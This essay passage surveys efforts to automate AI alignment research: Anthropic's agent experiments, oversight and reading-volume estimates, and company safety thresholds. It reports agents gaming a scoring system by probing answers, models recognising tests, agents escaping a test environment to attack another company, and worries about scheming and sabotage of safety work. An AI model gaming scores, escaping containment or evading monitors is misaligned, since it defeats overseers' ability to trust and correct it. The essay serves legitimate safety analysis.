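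The essay's main goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), researcher Jan Leike's idea of an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence directly could build the MVP first and then use it to get there much faster. The MVP might also be within reach even if people could never align a superintelligence unaided. This is a good argument for aiming at the MVP first, though it doesn't show that the MVP is achievable. People could also keep supervising an MVP, so building one would not by itself mean handing over control.

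Carlsmith thinks attempts to automate alignment research could fail if people cannot evaluate the research, if the AI is scheming, or if developers do not put in enough time, computing power and staff. He focuses most on evaluation, which is harder for some types of work than others. When the aim is to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users, anyone can see whether it improved. Much other alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which researchers propose explanations and test them with experiments. Conceptual research, such as judging whether an overall safety strategy makes sense, is the hardest to evaluate because people can only assess it by thinking and arguing. In fields that work this way, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, experts often disagree for decades.

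The essay therefore proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant a subtle mistake in a philosophical argument, find people who miss it, and test whether they catch it with an AI system's help. Agents could run many such studies and design new ones.

Scheming makes all of this harder, because a reviewer who reliably catches honest mistakes may miss deliberate ones. The first AI systems able to do this work might not scheme, or developers might detect and prevent scheming. Failing that, people could check the work thoroughly enough to use it even if a schemer produced it. Carlsmith calls this last option scary and would use it only long enough to find a way to rule out scheming. His answer to the shortage of time and resources is simply that developers would have to invest more and slow down capability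 research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic tested part of the plan in the project from April 2026 in which agents designed every experiment themselves. The problem they worked on was how people could train AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model to stand in for the people and a larger one for the smarter AI. The small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the larger model has to learn as much as it can from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

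PGR = (A − A_weak) / (A_max − A_weak)

A is the larger model's accuracy after training with a given method, A_weak is the small model's accuracy, and A_max is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If A_weak is 60%, A_max is 80% and a new method reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best one reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, much more than two people can work in a week.

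One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.75, trains the larger model on only half of the examples. It favours examples whose closest neighbours in the larger model's internal representations have the same label, since a label that differs from its neighbours' is more likely to be wrong. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive but described this one as alien. The agents did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague direction. Without this they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

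The figure of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and tune their methods to the test. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cases it found. Results on new kinds of data are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human score. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

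Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had reached 0.78 on the small models, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied it too simply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) cautions that the project does not make current models "general-purpose alignment scientists", because the team deliberately chose a problem with one objective score. The agents were good at raising that score, but nobody has yet shown that their methods help a model people use.

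### Ten known alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026, tested agents on ten alignment failures closer to the problems that developers face in released models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small open model. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any result, and another instance of Claude checked the code. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome.

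The score is the "safety headroom closed", which is the share of the distance from the original model's score to a perfect score that a method covers. For one benchmark it is

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

If the original model answers honestly 60% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time, the method has closed 30 of the available 40 percentage points, or 75%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The study also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

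The table gives the best results Chen and colleagues reported. The human figures include ideas that failed the check on abilities, and a dash means nobody submitted an idea.

| Failure | What the model does | Headroom closed by best agent method | By best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 68% |
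| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect the answer | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | – |
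| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 12% |

The agents' top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. To find out whether the methods depended on one small model, Chen and colleagues repeated the training on larger ones. The best method for deception, which the agents had found on a model with 2 billion parameters, also made a model with 9 billion less deceptive. Across all ten failures, the gains persisted in models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters, though these are still far smaller than the leading models. The study's cleanest test was an automated audit, because nobody had used it to choose these methods. In the audit, another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models did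 better on almost every part of it.

For the comparison with people, 28 researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. All had published on at least one of the failures, and they had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure. The scores were also noisy, so the best of 150 is likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

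Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either; they did about as well in 30 such runs as in 30 where they chose their own direction. This result may hold only when people have already defined the problem, as they had in both Anthropic projects. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, found that people still play a pivotal part in coming up with the ideas.

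In a smaller experiment that came closer to the full plan, a slightly weaker model corrected a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset, of roughly 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the headroom on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet was trying to raise the score on this audit, whereas Anthropic's own training had to cover much more than ten failures, so the two models may differ more than their scores do.

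The study's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, meaning ones researchers can already describe and measure. This is a major restriction because an agent has no score to improve when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, and such failures may be the most dangerous in a more capable model. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a fix would take far longer than 30 minutes.

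### Whether capability research pulls ahead

If agents are best at problems with clear scores, they may speed up capability research more than alignment research. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that a model cannot fake high performance on coding or mathematics, but can fake good behaviour. This slightly overstates the difference, since agents often cheat on coding tests. But people usually discover that a program is broken when they use it, whereas a model that only pretends to be aligned may behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm.

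Models can already tell when people are testing them. When Anthropic probed the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognised a test, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed this signal, misbehaviour rose modestly. Researchers have no score for some alignment questions, such as what an AI system should do when two people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

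Amdahl's law shows how large the difference in speed could be. Suppose agents make any work with a clear score ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. If 80% of capability research has clear scores, it speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. If only half of alignment research does, the factor is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. These shares are invented, but they show how a tool that speeds up both kinds of research can still leave alignment further behind.

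Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because much alignment research consists of experiments that run at computer speed and often need less computing power than capability experiments. Some work in capability research, biology and medicine is also hard to judge, so companies have strong commercial reasons to get better at evaluating it. However, mistakes are more serious in alignment. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if it wrongly judges a model to be safe. Better methods of evaluation could also arrive too late if companies automate AI research long before other sciences.

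The difference in speed also affects AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Lermen points out that building a reliable automated overseer is itself an unsolved alignment problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise counts the unverified alignment of overseers as a core research gap. One way around this is to have people and weaker models they already trust monitor the stronger ones, so that no one has to trust the strongest model. However, a weaker monitor may not understand everything it monitors.

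### When many checks share one mistake

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. They are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is predicting from tests how a model will behave in real use. Developers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and judge how far the results apply to real use.

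People make mistakes on these tasks too, but an agent's mistakes may be harder to find. Training on human approval teaches an agent to produce work that reviewers accept, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some of these errors are also unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign of one might be harm done by a model that developers had declared safe.

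Even correct results can mislead when people combine them. Suppose agents write ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose a model has a hidden fault and each of ten checks has a 20% chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they always fail together, the chance is still 20%, and the last nine checks add nothing. The table also shows the probability that the model has the fault after ten clean results, assuming that the probability was 50% beforehand and that the checks never raise false alarms. Each check misses the fault 20% of the time in every row.

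| How the checks fail | Chance that all ten miss the fault | Chance of a fault after ten clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| All together in 5% of cases, otherwise independently | 5% | 4.8% |
| Always together | 20% | 17% |

A developer who mistook the last case for the first would report a risk of one in ten million when the actual risk was one in six. A 5% chance of a shared failure makes a missed fault about 500,000 times as likely as it would be with independent checks. Running 100 checks of the same kind instead of ten would barely change the results in the last two rows.

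Human researchers also share assumptions, but copies of one model share their weights and training as well, and their work can be very similar. In Anthropic's August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, as did 95% of those for power seeking. Developers can make agents' work more varied, as Wen and colleagues did by giving them different starting directions. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that another model rated as novel. These did much better than the usual methods in the audit for power seeking but worse in the audit for sycophancy. For safety checks, combining different kinds of evidence, such as a model's behaviour and its internal activity, would probably help more, because one false assumption is less likely to undermine both.

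### Smaller questions and easier tasks

One way to handle hard judgements is to break them into parts that people can check. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a model is safe may still be able to tell whether an experiment had a proper control group. This approach is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides until they reach a point that a person can decide.

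Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they see two difficulties. Some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about an ordinary one. The second difficulty is combining the answers. Debate treats a claim much like a proof, which holds if every step holds, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, so reviewers could judge all ten checks in the table correctly and still get the total badly wrong.

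Carlsmith replies that an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, and that judging work at that level should be much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence. Researchers can also measure how well these methods work. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the model's help. So far, researchers have little practical experience with these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

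Another reply is to train agents on easy tasks and rely on the training to carry over to hard ones. If people can check answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the model can also be trusted at level 3. But a scheming model could do honest work at level 2 because it knows that people can check it there. Even an honest model might learn the wrong thing from its training. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will then design better ones. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only how to predict their results.

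The weak-to-strong experiment is directly relevant to this reply, because a teacher that is often wrong resembles a person judging work that is too hard for them. Anthropic hopes that methods that work across many subjects could train agents to judge less clear-cut work, such as planning a research project. The best method so far transferred well to mathematics and partly to code, but the method Anthropic tried on a production model made no clear difference. These results are encouraging for further research but too weak to justify trusting agents with judgements nobody can check.

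People could also reduce the amount of evidence they have to combine. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers could then examine each study closely and would have fewer hidden connections to look for. But a false assumption behind the original research could survive, because the new studies can score well even if the original conclusions are false.

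## What people can still check, and the rules being drawn up

Agents can write much faster than people can read, so any plan for human oversight has to deal with the volume of their work. Lermen estimated how large the gap could become. Suppose a company runs 10,000 research agents, and each writes 1,000 tokens a second. In a day they write

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 860 billion tokens,

or roughly a trillion. Now suppose that 1,000 full-time researchers do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. They read 600 million words a week, which averages about 86 million a day. The agents therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but allowing for this lowers the ratio only to about 7,500.

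The gap between what the agents write and what people can read would also grow. Lermen assumes that the number of agents rises in line with the world's AI computing power, which had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, the gap would grow more than 100-fold in four years, and the agents would then write about a million times as much as the same 1,000 people could read. With a doubling time of nine months, the gap would grow about 40-fold over the same period.

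### How much of it needs reading

Lermen's starting figures are probably high for a present-day company. Agents often wait for experiments to finish, and the estimate assumes that other agents use the computing power in the meantime. It also assumes enough chips to run experiments for 10,000 agents. With a tenth as many agents writing a tenth as fast, the ratio falls to about 100.

According to OpenAI's figures, its agents ran for about 25 hours per researcher per workday in September 2026. At 100 tokens a second, they would write roughly nine million tokens in that time, about 56 times what one person could read in an eight-hour day. At 1,000 tokens a second, the ratio would be about 560. Both ratios are smaller than in Lermen's example, but even at the lower one, people could not read everything the agents write.

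People don't need to read most of this text, because much of what an agent writes is routine commands, failed attempts and notes to itself. They can read a random sample instead, which works well for common problems. If a fault occurs in one session in 1,000, someone who reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in one session in a million, the chance is only 0.3%. Sampling can therefore measure ordinary errors and cheating but would probably miss rare sabotage. It also works only if the reader recognises the fault.

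Reviewers can give more attention to the work that matters most, such as the code that trains the next model and the tests of its safety. For the rest, they would need AI-written summaries. In Lermen's example, each page a person reads would have to summarise about 10,000 pages. Reviewers would have to trust the AI's choice of what to leave out, and that AI may miss the same problems as the agents whose work it summarises.

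People may also stop checking carefully. Lermen cites research on automation in other fields that found people check a system less once its first results are right. False alarms make them check even less. Some monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning, but agents trying to make AI more efficient might adopt designs that reason without readable text.

### What human approval would require

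In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award in computer science, proposed as a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval.

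It is unclear what a person has to approve under the red line. Weco's staff started AIDE² and left it running unattended for eight days, during which it accepted seven rewrites of a research agent. AIDE² stayed within the red line if approving the run is enough, but crossed it seven times if a person has to approve every improvement. The red line also requires "assistance", so a fully automated project might cross it even if someone had approved the project.

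Meaningful approval would also require the person to understand the work, have time to examine it and be able to refuse. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report on CSET's workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that researchers already struggle to fully understand the outputs of current systems. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can follow and to leave less time for review. A reviewer who had to approve 400 code changes in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each.

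The power to refuse work depends on the company as well as the reviewer. OpenAI used this power in July 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. But a reviewer who often delays valuable work will come under pressure to approve it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a professor interviewed for the study predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the process. A company could test whether review is still effective by planting serious faults in some of the work and counting how many of the faulty pieces its reviewers reject.

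### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues proposed four safeguards after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and policy. Each should be in place before AI reaches a certain level of ability.

| Safeguard | Deadline | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe | Before agents automate most internal research and engineering | Agents sabotage safety work |
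| Developers can detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Before agents automate most internal research and engineering | Agents start unauthorised training runs or do secret research |
| Developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks | Before agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | Governments learn of a threat too late to respond |
| Developers can stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software | Before agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | A stolen model keeps improving outside the company |

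The first safeguard, the most demanding, would require developers to inspect training data and experimental code for signs of sabotage, and would bar them from letting AI systems assess the evidence for safety without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The second addresses a danger that later became more concrete, when agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and attacked another company in July 2026.

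The paper defines most research as automated when losing AI agents would hurt a company's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have reached this point. If AI multiplies researchers' output by 2.5, as Kwa estimated, giving it up would cut output by 60%, while losing half the staff would probably cut it by no more than half. Kwa's estimate is uncertain, but a multiplier above about two would be enough.

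The second deadline would come much later, when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold, because software improvements alone may not be fast enough.

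The April 2025 paper also warned that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that began when it came out might not have been ready until after April 2027. The thresholds are not binding, and the paper describes them as communication tools rather than triggers for action.

### Company thresholds

Companies have written their own thresholds, which differ in what they measure and in what happens when a model reaches them. The Anthropic entries below are based on *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's policy and stock-market filings. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries describe the frameworks those companies published in 2025.

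| Company | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI | Closer monitoring of AI development, security research, alignment assessments and public risk reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
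| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI substantially speeds up AI progress | Stronger security for the model's weights |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security |

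Speed thresholds account for a whole company's use of AI, including many agents that could not replace a researcher on their own. But progress is hard to measure, and the result may arrive after the acceleration has begun. A test of one model can come earlier, though it may miss what many copies can do together.

The thresholds also reflect different worries. Google DeepMind's framework, as Clymer and colleagues quote it, focuses on misuse that leads to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Better security helps prevent theft, but it does not help people understand the research that agents do inside the company. Anthropic's measures address this second problem more directly. The company wants to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, which its policy calls "eyes on everything".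 It also plans to test models with interpretability methods, which examine their internal workings.

Only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold calls for a halt, and it requires either a superhuman research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace. A company could double its pace, and reach Anthropic's threshold, without meeting either of OpenAI's conditions. Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter and, according to Semafor, would have stopped training at a certain level of ability unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy also requires a roadmap of public safety goals. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals but that they are "not hard commitments".

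### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic defines a doubling as making as much progress in one year as it would make in two at its baseline pace. It compares the current pace with the fastest long period of progress before AI contributed much, and with the pace it would expect now without AI's help. The threshold also requires that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. The company can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

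An earlier dispute shows why acceleration needs a threshold separate from full automation. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field, but it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

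In June, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks. Anthropic then revised its threshold for AI research, as the contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) shows. In that report, Anthropic concluded that progress had not doubled, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic planned to keep one especially powerful model internal but was not slowing development broadly.

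METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

Anthropic changed its public position quickly as it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. The 26 October version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, the company added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already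 crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future progress. Forecasts suit an early warning because benchmark scores reflect research already done. However, Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR could not publish the forecasts it saw, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the decision.

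The exact date when a company's progress doubles in speed matters less than these changes of wording might suggest. METR judged that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, but thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. With an estimate this rough, no one can tell whether a company is just below a doubling or just above it. Safeguards that grow stronger as the estimate rises would be more sensible than ones that depend on it passing a doubling.

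It is still unclear what the decision will change. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications and will publish more. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Anthropic also said in the 2 November filing that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build leading models on its own without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible, and that it was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control.

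### What outsiders can see

Outside review depends on what companies allow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had far more access for its later study of acceleration. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can also request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August one, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

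Toner and colleagues propose three groups of indicators that would let outsiders track the automation of AI research more regularly: general AI capabilities, benchmarks of AI research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. The third group is the hardest to obtain because almost all the information comes from what companies choose to publish. According to the workshop report, some governments have recently passed transparency rules for advanced AI, but these rules do not focus on automated research.

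Clymer and colleagues suggest internal measures that companies could track, including how much code agents write on their own, whether agents can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how useful technical staff find the agents. Each of these measures has flaws, as the disputes over Anthropic's code and staff surveys show. Collecting the same figures every few months would at least make sudden changes easier to notice. Toner and colleagues caution that better data may not settle the argument about an intelligence explosion, because experts would interpret the same data using different assumptions.

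Government testing has had a similar gap. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AISI and its US counterpart assessed models only before public release and had no way to track the systems companies used internally. This matters because a company can use a model for research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Their most common reason was that releasing such a system would help competitors. Another was that computing power might be worth more for research than for serving customers. Those who expected public release mainly cited the need for revenue.

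Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found mostly through relevant papers, workshops and personal contacts, so people who already took the subject seriously may have been more likely to take part. Researchers at leading companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics. Participants disagreed on whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

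Chan and Huamani report that President Trump's administration in the United States has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that people must always remain in control of AI. His office said that Britain would pursue this during its G20 presidency in 2027, together with rules on disclosing risks and on independent checks. Such an agreement would raise the same question as the 2024 red line about how much a person must understand and decide to be in control.

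Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and obtain METR's unredacted report. Elected officials could then examine the evidence without publishing details that could help other developers.

### Whether to slow down

The main argument for slowing down is that safety work needs time. Clymer and colleagues describe an "adaptation lag", in which developers and governments are still responding to one set of capabilities when the next arrives. A slower pace would give developers longer to test each model and governments longer to prepare for it. It would also give researchers time to test whether agents can be trusted with alignment research before people rely on them.

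Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In a statement quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, the company wrote that it would "likely be a good thing" if the world could effectively slow development to deal with the technology's implications. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled in speed by then.

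Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company's main business plan relies on AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, Anthropic's investors are funding the acceleration that its chief executive wants the industry to limit.

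The worry about rivals is partly justified. If two companies are level and both are progressing at twice the old pace, a three-month pause by one gives the other a lead that would once have taken six months to build. The pause could make matters worse if the company that continues is also the less careful one. This is a good argument against expecting one company to stop for long, but not against a pause that covers both.

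A joint slowdown would still delay any medical, scientific or economic benefits that depend on more capable models, and perhaps some safety research too. Less would be lost if companies kept selling existing models and improving how they are used, and slowed only the development of stronger ones. Whether the extra time would justify the delay depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is at the current pace, and experts disagree widely about that.

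Checking that everyone kept the agreement may be the hardest part. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was very uncertain, even though METR had internal data and the company's cooperation. A company that secretly broke a promise to slow down would be much harder to assess, especially if it kept its best models internal. Inspectors could more easily count chips and look for very large training runs. Limits on these would slow one source of progress, but agents could keep finding more efficient algorithms for the chips a company already had.
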